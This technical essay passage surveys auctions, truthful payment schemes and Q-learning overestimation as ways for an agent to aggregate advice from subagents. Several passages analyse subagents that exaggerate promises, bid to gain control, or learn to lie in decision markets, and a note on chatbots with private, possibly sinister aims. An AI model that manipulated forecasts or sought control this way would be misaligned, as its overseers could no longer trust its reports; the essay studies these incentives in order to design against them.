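A second-price auction removes the reason to shade, because a subagent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If B's subagent bids 0.55 for a plan worth 0.45, the exaggeration changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid lies between those two numbers, and then the subagent pays more than it earns. Against A's honest bid of 0.50, it would win at a loss of 0.05. Bidding too little changes the outcome only when the subagent misses a profitable win. Bidding honestly is therefore never worse than bidding any other amount, whatever the rivals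 do. But it isn't always strictly better. B's subagent loses to A whether it bids 0.45 or 0.20, so the agent can't rely on losing bids as forecasts.

### Promises, tests and records

These arguments assume that subagents know what their plans are worth and try to make money. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) make neither assumption in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They wanted a standard of rationality for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which doesn't help an agent that can't calculate it.

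The agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. In each round it picks one option and observes a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for options the agent passes over, because those rewards can depend on the choice. For example, an offer may have a reward of 1 only if the agent's program turns it down.

In every round, each subagent, which the paper calls a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward for it. A subagent can be any program that runs within a given time limit. The agent also estimates the reward it will get from its own choice. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two criteria.

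The first criterion is no overestimation. If eₜ is the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward it gets, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must not stay above zero in the long run.

The other criterion, coverage, limits when the agent may ignore its subagents. A subagent outpromises the agent in a round when its promise exceeds the agent's estimate. The agent tests a subagent by taking the option it recommends, and the subagent's record is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests. If a subagent outpromises the agent infinitely often, its record in those rounds must fall without limit. The agent can keep rejecting a subagent's higher promises only if the evidence against that subagent keeps growing.

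Either criterion is easy to meet alone, but an agent that meets both must choose well. Always estimating 1 satisfies coverage without any testing, since no subagent can promise more, and always estimating 0 avoids overestimation however badly the agent chooses. Suppose each round offers a choice between a remote digit of π and a sure payment that varies from round to round. One subagent recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests yield 0.5 on average and this subagent's record rises. The agent's estimate must therefore end up at least as high as both promises. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much. In all but a vanishing share of rounds, it must take the digit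 when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above.

More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward in each round, the agent's average reward eventually matches the average of those minimums.

A simpler theory would drop the promises and have the agent follow whichever subagent's advice has brought the most reward. The paper gives an example of how this fails. Suppose each option is a number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. One subagent always recommends the highest number. The other recommends the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and the highest otherwise. If the agent tests the first subagent mainly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, the second looks better even though its advice is worse. Promises correct for this by letting the agent compare each reward with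 what the subagent expected in that round.

### The auction

An agent can meet both criteria by holding a first-price auction in every round. Each subagent has a wealth, and its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward:

new wealth = old wealth + allowance − bid + reward

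Losing bidders receive only the allowance, a small payment that lets subagents recover from losses. Each subagent's total allowance must grow without limit, while the combined allowance of all subagents, averaged over rounds, must shrink to zero. In the paper's example, subagent i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the first-price format for simplicity and note that a second-price auction would also work.

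The proof that this agent does not overestimate is a matter of bookkeeping. Let every subagent start with nothing. A winner never bids more than it has and rewards are never negative, so no wealth ever falls below zero. Money enters through allowances and rewards and leaves only through winning bids, which are also the agent's estimates. After T rounds,

total wealth = total allowance + Σ(rₜ − eₜ) ≥ 0

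and therefore

average overestimation = (1/T) Σ(eₜ − rₜ) ≤ (total allowance)/T

The second condition makes the right-hand side shrink to zero. With the example allowance, the limit is 0.085 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 1,000. The total allowance also includes any wealth the subagents start with.

Nothing in the proof depends on why a promise was too high. It covers honest error, deliberate inflation and the optimizer's curse alike.

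Coverage follows from the same accounts. Suppose a subagent outpromises the agent infinitely often. In each of those rounds, its wealth must have been lower than its promise, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the agent's estimate would have been at least that high. Its wealth was therefore below 1 in those rounds, but its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost an unlimited sum in tests.

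### A subagent that promises too much

Suppose there is no allowance, and a subagent with a wealth of 1 promises 0.9 for a plan that always earns 0.5. Its rival honestly promises 0.55 and has enough wealth to cover that promise.

| Round | Exaggerator's wealth | Exaggerator's bid | Rival's bid | Agent's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
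| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The exaggerator wins twice and then drops out. The agent overestimates by 0.50 in total, equal to the wealth the exaggerator lost, but gives up only 0.10 in reward. Without a rival, the exaggerator would go on winning with bids of 0.50. It would still promise 0.9, but the agent would correctly expect 0.5.

With an allowance, the exaggerator wins again from time to time. Once it has collected a little over 0.05, it can outbid the rival, and winning once drops it back to 0.50. If it receives 1/n in round n, collecting that much takes about 51 rounds starting from round 1,000 and about 5,100 starting from round 100,000. The agent therefore keeps testing the exaggerator forever, but less and less often, and would notice if the exaggerator's plan improved. These tests serve the same purpose as random choice in decision markets.

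The agent in this example uses the maximum rule throughout, so the discontinuity that Ngo suspected remains. But with the auction, a subagent that crosses it by outbidding the highest rival bid, z, earns about μ − z instead of a fixed prize. This amount is positive only if the subagent's plan is worth more than z.

Shading also matters less here than in an ordinary auction. If a subagent promises 0.45 for a plan worth 0.50, another program can recommend the same plan and promise 0.49. Coverage applies to every program within the time limit, so the agent's estimate has to rise to the highest promise that any subagent reliably keeps.

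### Why the theory does not require randomness

Many theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what some better option would have earned. In problems where the environment predicts the agent's choice, keeping regret low can require randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they object to making it a condition of rationality. They argue that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the situation, and that an agent might lack a source of randomness that its environment can't predict.

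Their stronger objection is that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

and its regret is p²/4. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. One that always takes option 2 has no regret and earns 0.25. Philosophers disagree about the rational choice in problems like this one, which is a version of Newcomb's problem, but it would be odd for a theory to demand the policy with the lowest possible reward.

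The objection is only to requiring randomness. An agent may have other reasons to use a soft rule, such as to keep trying all its plans, and it then needs payments that suit that rule.

### Truthful payments for softmax

Charging the winner its own bid works badly with softmax. A subagent that bids x for a plan worth μ expects p(μ − x), where p is its plan's chance of being chosen. Since p rises with the bid at the rate βp(1 − p), the best bid falls short of the plan's value by

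μ − x = 1/(β(1 − p))

At β = 10, every subagent therefore understates its chances by more than 0.1. The subagents with the best chances understate most, which narrows the gaps between bids. The equilibrium bids for A, B and C are about 0.31, 0.29 and 0.18, and the agent's expected reward falls to 0.453, from 0.467 under softmax with honest bids.

Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, found payments that make softmax exactly truthful. McSherry and Talwar's version limited the gain from lying, and these payments remove it. Each subagent reports a value for every plan, and the agent applies softmax to the totals. It then charges subagent i

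chargeᵢ = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βOₐ) − [Σₐ pₐOₐ + H/β]

where Oₐ is the total value that the other subagents report for plan a, pₐ is the probability of that plan and H is the entropy of the choice. The logarithm is the highest value that the expression in brackets could reach if subagent i had no say. The charge is thus the loss that i's report imposes on the others, with randomness counted as something of value.

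The proof takes only a few lines. Subtract the charge from subagent i's own expected value, and what remains is

[expected total value for all subagents + H/β] − (a term that i's report cannot change)

Softmax chooses the probabilities that maximise the bracket, using the reported values. If subagent i reports truthfully, softmax maximises exactly what subagent i wants maximised. Any other report can only lead to probabilities that suit subagent i less well, whatever the others report.

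As β grows, the entropy term vanishes and the scheme becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method that charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others. When each subagent cares only about its own plan, this is the second-price auction. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) interprets the softmax version as the same mechanism with one extra player who cares only about entropy.

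These are the charges when β = 10 and each subagent receives reward only from its own plan.

| Plan | True value | Chance of being chosen | Average charge when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

B's subagent has an expected profit of 0.042 if it reports 0.45. Reporting 0.55 raises its chance of winning to 0.59 but lowers its expected profit to 0.030, because the charge rises too.

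Huang and Kannan extend the result to a softmax that starts from unequal default probabilities, the form active inference uses when it includes habits. They also point to a general condition for truthful payments to exist. When each subagent cares about one plan, the condition requires only that raising a report never lowers that plan's chance of being chosen. Softmax and the maximum rule both meet this condition, so an agent that can charge its subagents can keep them honest under either rule.

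The charges are easy to calculate for a short list of plans, but the exact calculation can be intractable for very large sets of outcomes, such as all the ways of matching companies to oil fields. Approximating the charges makes the scheme only approximately truthful.

### Subagents that want control

Truthful payments get a subagent to reveal what winning is worth to it, which may differ from what the plan is worth to the agent. Suppose B's subagent would give up 0.10 of wealth to be in control. In a second-price auction its best bid is 0.55, the reward of 0.45 plus the 0.10. It beats A, pays 0.50 and loses 0.05 of wealth, which is less than it would give up for control. Huang and Kannan's charges have the same weakness, because the subagent would truthfully report that plan B is worth 0.55 to it.

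Limiting bids by wealth at least limits the harm a subagent can do. If its rivals bid what their plans are worth, the reward the agent loses can't exceed the wealth the subagent spends. Suppose B's subagent starts with a wealth of 1, receives no allowance and always bids just over A's honest bid of 0.50. It loses about 0.05 each time and can win ten times before it has too little left to outbid A. The agent loses 0.50 in reward over those ten wins, compared with 0.10 from the cruder exaggerator in the earlier example, so a subagent that exaggerates as little as possible does more harm in total.

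The ceiling gives less protection when a subagent can save. Suppose a subagent repeatedly pays 0.45 for control to carry out a plan worth 0.50, earning 0.05 each time. Eighteen such wins add 0.90 to its wealth. It could then bid just over 0.90 to carry out a plan worth 0.10 in place of one worth 0.90. The agent's average estimate would still be no higher than its average reward, because the eighteen small underestimates offset the large overestimate. But the agent would have lost 0.80 on a single decision, possibly the most important one.

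All of these schemes also need a reward that the agent can observe and that reflects what it values. A subagent that can inflate its plan's observed reward will profit from the auction even if the plan is bad.

### Honest bidders

An auction also penalises honest mistakes. If ten subagents with equally good plans bid their honest estimates, the optimizer's curse makes the winner of a first-price auction overpay by an average of 1.54σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of their errors. A second-price auction still leaves an average loss of 1.00σ, because the second-highest estimate is also too high.

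A subagent can avoid these losses by shrinking its own estimate towards a prior before it bids. Under a plain choice rule, the agent has to do the shrinking and needs to know how noisy each subagent's estimates are. An auction gives each subagent a reason to learn how noisy its own estimates are. Bidding becomes more complicated, even in a second-price auction, when several subagents value the same plan from different evidence. A subagent that wins learns that its rivals valued the plan less, and how much it should allow for this depends on how they bid.

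Bad luck can also prevent a subagent that has made no mistake from competing. Suppose a plan yields a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its subagent bids its entire wealth of 0.50. Half the time, its first win leaves it with nothing. If a rival bids 0.45 and the subagent receives 1/n in round n, a loss at round 1,000 leaves it unable to match the rival's bid for nearly 570 rounds. The proofs of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by using subagents that promise slightly less than they expect to deliver, so that their wealth tends to rise.

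### How long the long run is

The guarantees concern averages over an unlimited number of rounds, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. The speed at which they get there depends on the allowance. Suppose an established subagent bids 0.40 in every round, and the tenth subagent on the list knows of a plan worth 0.50 but starts with nothing. The tenth subagent has to wait until its allowance reaches 0.40. The table compares the paper's example with a more generous schedule that also meets both conditions.

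| Allowance of subagent i in round n | Limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds until the tenth subagent can bid 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | 0.012 | 0.00002 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 1/(√n·i²) | 0.10 | 0.003 | about 430 |

The allowance is in effect a budget for trying out unproven subagents. With a larger allowance, the system finds good plans sooner, but subagents with bad plans also win more often.

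### Plans with several steps

A boundedly rational inductive agent is also myopic, because it aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of later rounds. This rules out even simple investments. Suppose the earlier maze with the cue has a reward of 1 in one arm and nothing in the other. Visiting the cue earns nothing in that round, so a subagent that recommends the visit can't promise any reward. The agent therefore enters an arm at random and earns 0.5 on average.

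An old remedy is to have each winner pay its bid to the previous winner. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies it to populations of language-model agents. Once the agent has seen the cue, the right to enter the correct arm is worth 1. If subagents bid that much for it, the subagent that led the agent to the cue receives 1. That subagent could therefore bid up to 1 for its own step without losing money, and outbid any subagent that wants to enter an arm blindly.

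This depends on competition at every step. If only one subagent understands the cue and the others bid 0.5, that subagent can win by bidding slightly more than 0.5, and the subagent that went to the cue earns no more than a blind guess would have. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses second-price auctions among cloned subagents and shows that the best overall policy is then an equilibrium among subagents that each pursue their own profit. A clone values acting as much as the original does, so the second-highest bid equals the full value of the step, and the earlier subagent receives all of it.

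Qi and colleagues limit overbidding by not letting subagents choose their bids. Their system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction it can enter and then keeps that bid fixed, so the newcomer gets at least one trial. The system removes subagents whose wealth drops below zero. If every bid is within δ of what the bidder's action is worth, the winner's action is worth at most 2δ less than the best one, since the winner may bid δ too much and the subagent with the best action δ too little. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes a market in which subagents trade separate parts of the agent's situation, called goods, so that they can specialise more and work in parallel.

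A subagent could instead buy control of a whole plan with a single payment, but the agent then has to decide whether rivals may take over midway. If they may not, a subagent that bought control early can keep it even after a better plan appears. If they may take over by outbidding the original payment, subagents have less reason to start good plans. Suppose a plan will earn 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and everyone learns which after the first step. If a subagent pays 0.50 for the plan, a rival will offer slightly more than 0.50 after good news and nothing after bad news. The subagent ends up with about 0.50 or 0.25, an average of 0.375, so it will not bid more than that for a plan worth 0.50. A second rival would help, because competition after good news would push the price towards 0.75.

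Getting subagents to bid truthfully is even harder when they have their own goals. The note *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents* describes several chatbots that jointly control one conversation, each with a private and possibly sinister aim. It leaves open whether any bidding scheme could get each chatbot to reveal how much it values every possible next reply. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism handles a single choice among fixed outcomes, but in a conversation, how much a chatbot values a reply depends on which chatbots will win the later auctions, and therefore on how all of them will bid.

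## Experiments with learning algorithms

A program that learns the values of actions by Q-learning has no subagents with their own aims, so any overestimate comes from error, not deliberate exaggeration. The program applies the maximum rule to its own estimates at every step of learning and uses each result in later estimates. Experiments with Q-learning therefore show how the rule affects noisy estimates when an agent applies it millions of times.

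### How noise becomes overestimation

Suppose a program in state s takes action a, receives a reward r and ends up in a new state s′. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target is calculated as if the program will next take the action that looks best. If the estimates are noisy, that action tends to look better than it is, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

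Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect. If n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −e and e, the target is too high by an average of

γe(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, e = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the excess is 0.06. The program then uses the inflated estimate in the targets for earlier states, where it takes a maximum again. If the same error arises at every step of a long task, the total excess approaches 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be large in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and small in games with few good moves.

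Discounting makes the problem worse. Far from a goal, one more step towards it changes the discounted value only slightly, so a small overestimate can reverse the ranking of two actions. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, on a 60-step path with five possible actions at each step and a goal worth 1, Q-learning should fail if e exceeds about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

They tested this on a simulated robot that earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision. The robot used one of six methods to estimate values for situations it had not met. The best method, which used stored examples, failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. Two others never did better than moving at random. With a fourth, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

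Noise in the rewards has the same effect even if the program stores a separate value for every action. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) used Q-learning to estimate the values of 170 different $1 roulette bets and of walking away. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, the estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67.

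Every bet leads back to the same table, so the errors compound. If the highest estimate stayed $1 above the typical one, the typical estimate would settle near $18, because −0.05 + 0.95 × 19 is about 18. The errors also fade slowly because the program gave its nth update a weight of 1/n. With that weighting, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks only in proportion to n^(−0.05), losing just 29% of its size between the hundredth update and the hundred-thousandth. Giving later updates more weight lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

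### Picking with one estimate and valuing with another

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. To update the first set, the program picks the action with the highest estimate in that set for the new state, but takes the action's value from the second set. This is the same safeguard as having one group of subagents choose a plan and another group value it.

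The double estimate can be too low, because the action with the highest estimate in the first set is not always the best one. Suppose two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.4, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. With one set, the highest estimate averages 0.520, which is 0.020 above the true maximum. With two sets, the worse action has the higher estimate in the first set 24% of the time, so the value from the second set averages 0.476, which is 0.024 below the true maximum. If all the actions are equally good, the double estimate is correct on average.

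In roulette, double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, its estimate of the starting state's value was about as inaccurate as Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, yet it earned clearly higher rewards. Choices depend on the order of the estimates, so an estimate's average error is a poor guide to how well the program chooses.

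Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for the same bias in DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network and learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested, even though the games were deterministic. They also proved that overestimation does not require random or independent errors. If the errors for m equally good actions add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it is too high by at least 0.058.

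DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilise learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy to value the action that the current network picked, and called the result Double DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the mean from 241% to 330%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply, while Double DQN learned far more steadily.

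Performance got worse in some games, however. In Centipede, the score fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN had played optimally despite slightly overestimating. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the harm from overestimation to overestimates that differ between states and actions.

### Softer updates

Another remedy replaces the maximum in the target with a softmax average, Σ pᵢrᵢ, in which higher estimates get more weight. This can make learning unstable, because raising the best estimate also increases its weight, so the average can rise by more than the estimate did. With values of 0 and 0.24 and β = 10, the average rises 1.10 times as fast as the higher value. If the discount factor is 0.98, an error can then grow from one update to the next.

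Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, built a problem with two states in which this happens. At β = 16.55, the estimates had two separate resting points, and a learning program moved back and forth between them. Asadi and Littman proposed an alternative called mellowmax:

(1/β) log[(1/n) Σ exp(βrᵢ)]

If no estimate changes by more than d, mellowmax doesn't change by more than d, so repeated updates settle on a single answer. In 200 randomly generated problems, planning with softmax failed to settle within 1,000 rounds in eight cases, while planning with mellowmax always settled. For plans A, B and C, with reports of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30 and β = 10, mellowmax gives 0.446, the softmax average is 0.467 and the maximum is 0.50. Mellowmax equals the softmax average with the same β minus (log n − H)/β, and it never exceeds that average because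 H, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, is at most log n.

Asadi and Littman were concerned with stability. Song, Parr and Carin (2018) studied overestimation directly in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*. They changed only the target in DQN, not how it chose actions, so any improvement came from how the program valued its future choices. The table shows average scores over five training runs.

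| Game | Maximum | Softmax average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Song and colleagues tried sharpness settings of 1, 5 and 10 for the two soft methods and reported the best score, while the maximum has no setting to tune. Because of the optimizer's curse, this makes the soft methods look slightly better than they are. That bias can't explain the gap in Asterix, where DQN's estimates grew until training broke down.

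Song and colleagues also proved that when all actions are equally good, the overestimate increases with β. But a low β can make the program underestimate, and the best setting varied between games. In Seaquest, softmax combined with Double DQN scored 272 at β = 1 and 6,254 at β = 10, compared with 5,695 for Double DQN alone. In Asterix, the combination did best at β = 5, scoring 10,266 compared with 5,524 for Double DQN alone.

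### Overestimation in 2025 and 2026

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. Double DQN chooses an action with one network and values it with an older copy of the same network, so the two share many of their errors. The paper's method trains two sets of estimates and uses each to value the actions chosen by the other. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 of the games, performed better in 47, and had a 31% higher overall score.

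In that version, the two sets share most of one network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set its own network, overestimation often turned into underestimation, and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Training the separate networks on strictly separate data lowered the estimates further and made play much worse. Greater independence makes the second estimate less biased, but the two sets then lose the benefit of learning together. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance.

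Other recent work also treats the bias as something to tune. For tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, a popular method takes the lower of two estimates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) is one of several attempts to correct the underestimation this can cause. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a minimum size for Q-learning's overestimation in a simple problem. This minimum holds however the program explores, as long as it explores enough, and it rises with the number of actions and the variance of the rewards.

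In tests with many actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that double Q-learning and a related method underestimated, while the other existing methods overestimated. It proposes a method with a setting that shifts the bias from negative to positive. The best value of that setting rises roughly in proportion to the number of actions, so it would need to be higher for a longer list of plans.

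Besides the maximum, a neural network's generalization between similar states can inflate values. When the network learns that an action turned out well in one state, it tends to raise its estimate for the same action in similar states. The next state is often similar, so the action now looks best there too, and the next update raises the original estimate again. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found signs of this loop in the Atari game Alien, where the action that looked best in the next state was unusually often the one the program had just taken. When the program replays a single experience repeatedly, the inflation stops at a finite limit. A softer target would weaken the loop but not eliminate it, because the inflated action would still get extra weight.

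### Modules with their own rewards

A learner made of modules more closely resembles an agent with subagents. In W-learning, which Mark Humphrys developed in the 1990s, each module learns from its own rewards and proposes an action with a weight attached. The agent takes the action with the highest weight. The weight estimates how much the module would lose if the agent followed another module.

Suppose module 1 values actions a and b at 0.90 and 0.85, while module 2 values them at 0.20 and 0.60. If the agent followed the highest value, it would take action a, for a total of 1.10 across the two modules. Under W-learning, module 1 has a weight of only 0.05, because it values the two actions almost equally, and module 2 has a weight of 0.40. The agent therefore takes action b, for a total of 1.45.

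In W-learning, a module updates its weight after decisions it loses, by comparing what it expected from its own action with what it got from the winner's. A decision market, by contrast, can score only forecasts about the plan that won. But a fixed formula computes the weights in W-learning from experience, so the method doesn't test whether modules would exaggerate if they could choose their own weights.

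The weights also depend on the scale of each module's rewards. If module 1's designer had multiplied all its rewards by ten, its weight would be 0.50 and the agent would take action a. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas examined this problem in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006), for modules written by different programmers with no common scale for rewards. Without a common scale, the agent has to combine the modules' preferences much as an election combines voters' rankings. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Bhat and colleagues proposed giving the part that chooses between modules its own reward, which makes it a kind of benevolent dictator.

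Even with a common scale and perfect estimates, modules can overvalue a state by misjudging who will be in control. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche et al., 2017) studies this problem in an agent that adds up the values several advisors give each action. If an advisor plans as though it alone will control the agent from the next step onward, it overvalues states where the advisors disagree about what to do next.

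For example, suppose an agent stands where three corridors meet, one step from a fruit worth 1 in each. Each advisor is rewarded for a different fruit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table shows the value each advisor assigns to entering the first corridor and to waiting for one step.

| | Enter the first corridor | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor for the first fruit | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Advisor for the second fruit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
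| Advisor for the third fruit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Total | 2.62 | 2.70 |

Waiting has the higher total because each advisor computes its values as if it will send the agent to its own fruit on the next step. The agent faces the same choice after waiting, so it waits forever and earns no reward. Collecting the fruits one after another would have been worth 2.47. The values would be correct if each advisor really did take over, so the failure does not come from random error or exaggeration. With corridors of this kind, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above one half.

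Softmax would eventually make this agent move, because it gives every action some chance of being chosen, but waiting would still look best at the junction. Laroche and colleagues propose that advisors plan for the actions the agent will actually choose. The value of waiting forever is then zero. They also consider advisors that make no assumption about who will be in control, and find that these handle dangerous areas inefficiently.

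### Learners that bid

In Eric Baum's Hayek system, from the late 1990s, small programs bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The system removes programs that lose too much money and adds mutated copies of successful ones. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Igor Durdanovic report that a population of initially random programs learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of at most eight blocks.

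This is evidence that payments can assign credit along a very long chain of steps. It is weaker evidence about honest bidding, because the programs did not choose their bids strategically. Overbidders went broke and underbidders lost auctions, but no program searched for ways to profit at the expense of the whole system.

The learners in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* adjust their own bids in second-price auctions. Without a clone, a subagent with the best action has little reason to learn exactly what the action is worth. If the action is worth 0.8 and the best rival bid is 0.6, every bid above 0.6 earns the same 0.2. In the experiments, subagents with clones bid closer to the true values than those without.

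### Learning to report in a decision market

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer used simulated learners to test the incentives in decision markets. An agent chooses between two urns and wants one of the red type. Two-thirds of the balls in a red-type urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue-type urn. Each round starts with a new public forecast of the probability that each urn is of the red type. The subagents then take turns seeing the colour of a ball from one of the urns and revising the forecasts. Each subagent earns whatever its revision adds to the log score for the chosen urn.

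The subagents start with random strategies and adjust them in small steps towards whatever has earned more. Nothing tells them to be honest.

In the first set of simulations, the agent picked the more promising urn 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It also divided each score by the probability of its choice, which makes honesty the best strategy. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 subagents, with one ball each, all learned to produce nearly correct final forecasts. They did about as well as a single learner that saw all the balls and, unlike the single learner, didn't need more training as the number of balls grew. Choosing the less promising urn 10% of the time lowered the average reward.

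Wang and Pfeiffer then switched to the maximum rule, with a single subagent that saw one ball. In most runs, the subagent still learned to report accurately. In others, it learned to lower the forecast for the urn it knew nothing about. Suppose the forecasts start at 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, and the subagent draws a red ball from urn 1. The correct forecast for urn 1 is now 0.67. If the subagent reports honestly, the agent picks urn 2, and the subagent earns nothing because it hasn't improved that urn's forecast. If it also lowers the forecast for urn 2 to 0.6, the agent picks urn 1 and the subagent expects to earn 0.057.

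The subagents learned this trick only for red balls. After a blue ball, the correct forecast for urn 1 drops to 0.33. Getting the agent to pick urn 1 would again earn the subagent 0.057, but it would have to lower the forecast for urn 2 from 0.7 to below 0.33. With a smaller reduction, such as to 0.6, urn 2 still has the higher forecast and the subagent loses 0.022 on average. A learner that improves in small steps encounters this loss first and moves back toward the correct forecast.

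The accurate subagents could have earned more by lying, and their starting strategies determined whether they found the lie, so their accuracy doesn't show that honesty is the most profitable strategy under the maximum rule. A simulation in which learners discover a profitable lie proves that the incentive exists under those rules, but when learners stay honest, a better search might still find a lie they missed. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest methods that search all strategies at once, which would require far more computation.

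With three subagents and the maximum rule, the first subagent overstated the chances of both urns, and the next two corrected it. The final forecasts were as accurate as under the 90/10 rule, but the first subagent received most of the score.

A simplified case shows why a subagent gains by overstating the forecasts for both urns. Suppose both forecasts start at 0.5 and the first subagent sees no ball. The second draws a ball from urn 1, the third draws one from urn 2, and they set the forecasts to their correct values. The agent picks an urn that produced a red ball if either did, so the urn it picks is of the red type 58% of the time. The market scores only the forecast for that urn. By reporting 0.58 for both urns, the first subagent gains 0.014 on average, about a quarter of the total, without contributing any information. Under the 90/10 rule with weighted scores, it would lose 0.028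 with the same report.

The first subagent has no stake in which urn wins and raises both forecasts equally, so this differs from the overstatement that Ngo worries about. In effect, the subagent is forecasting how good the winner will be. The agent loses nothing as long as later subagents know to correct for the increase, but the payments no longer reflect who supplied the information. That would matter in a system where subagents' earnings determine their future influence, as in an auction that limits bids by wealth.

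### Training subagents to compete

Hudson tested the zero-sum payments, which reward subagents for beating each other, in a larger artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true outcome probabilities, which also depended on eight features of the situation. The agent took the most favourable forecast for each action and then chose an action by softmax.

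Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training. Each update accounted for how changing a forecast would affect both its accuracy and the agent's choice. Softmax makes this calculation possible because every small change in a forecast slightly changes the probability of each choice. Under the maximum rule, most small changes don't affect the choice, which helps explain why Wang and Pfeiffer's learners often missed profitable lies. A soft rule may therefore make manipulation easier to learn, even where it reduces the gain from manipulation.

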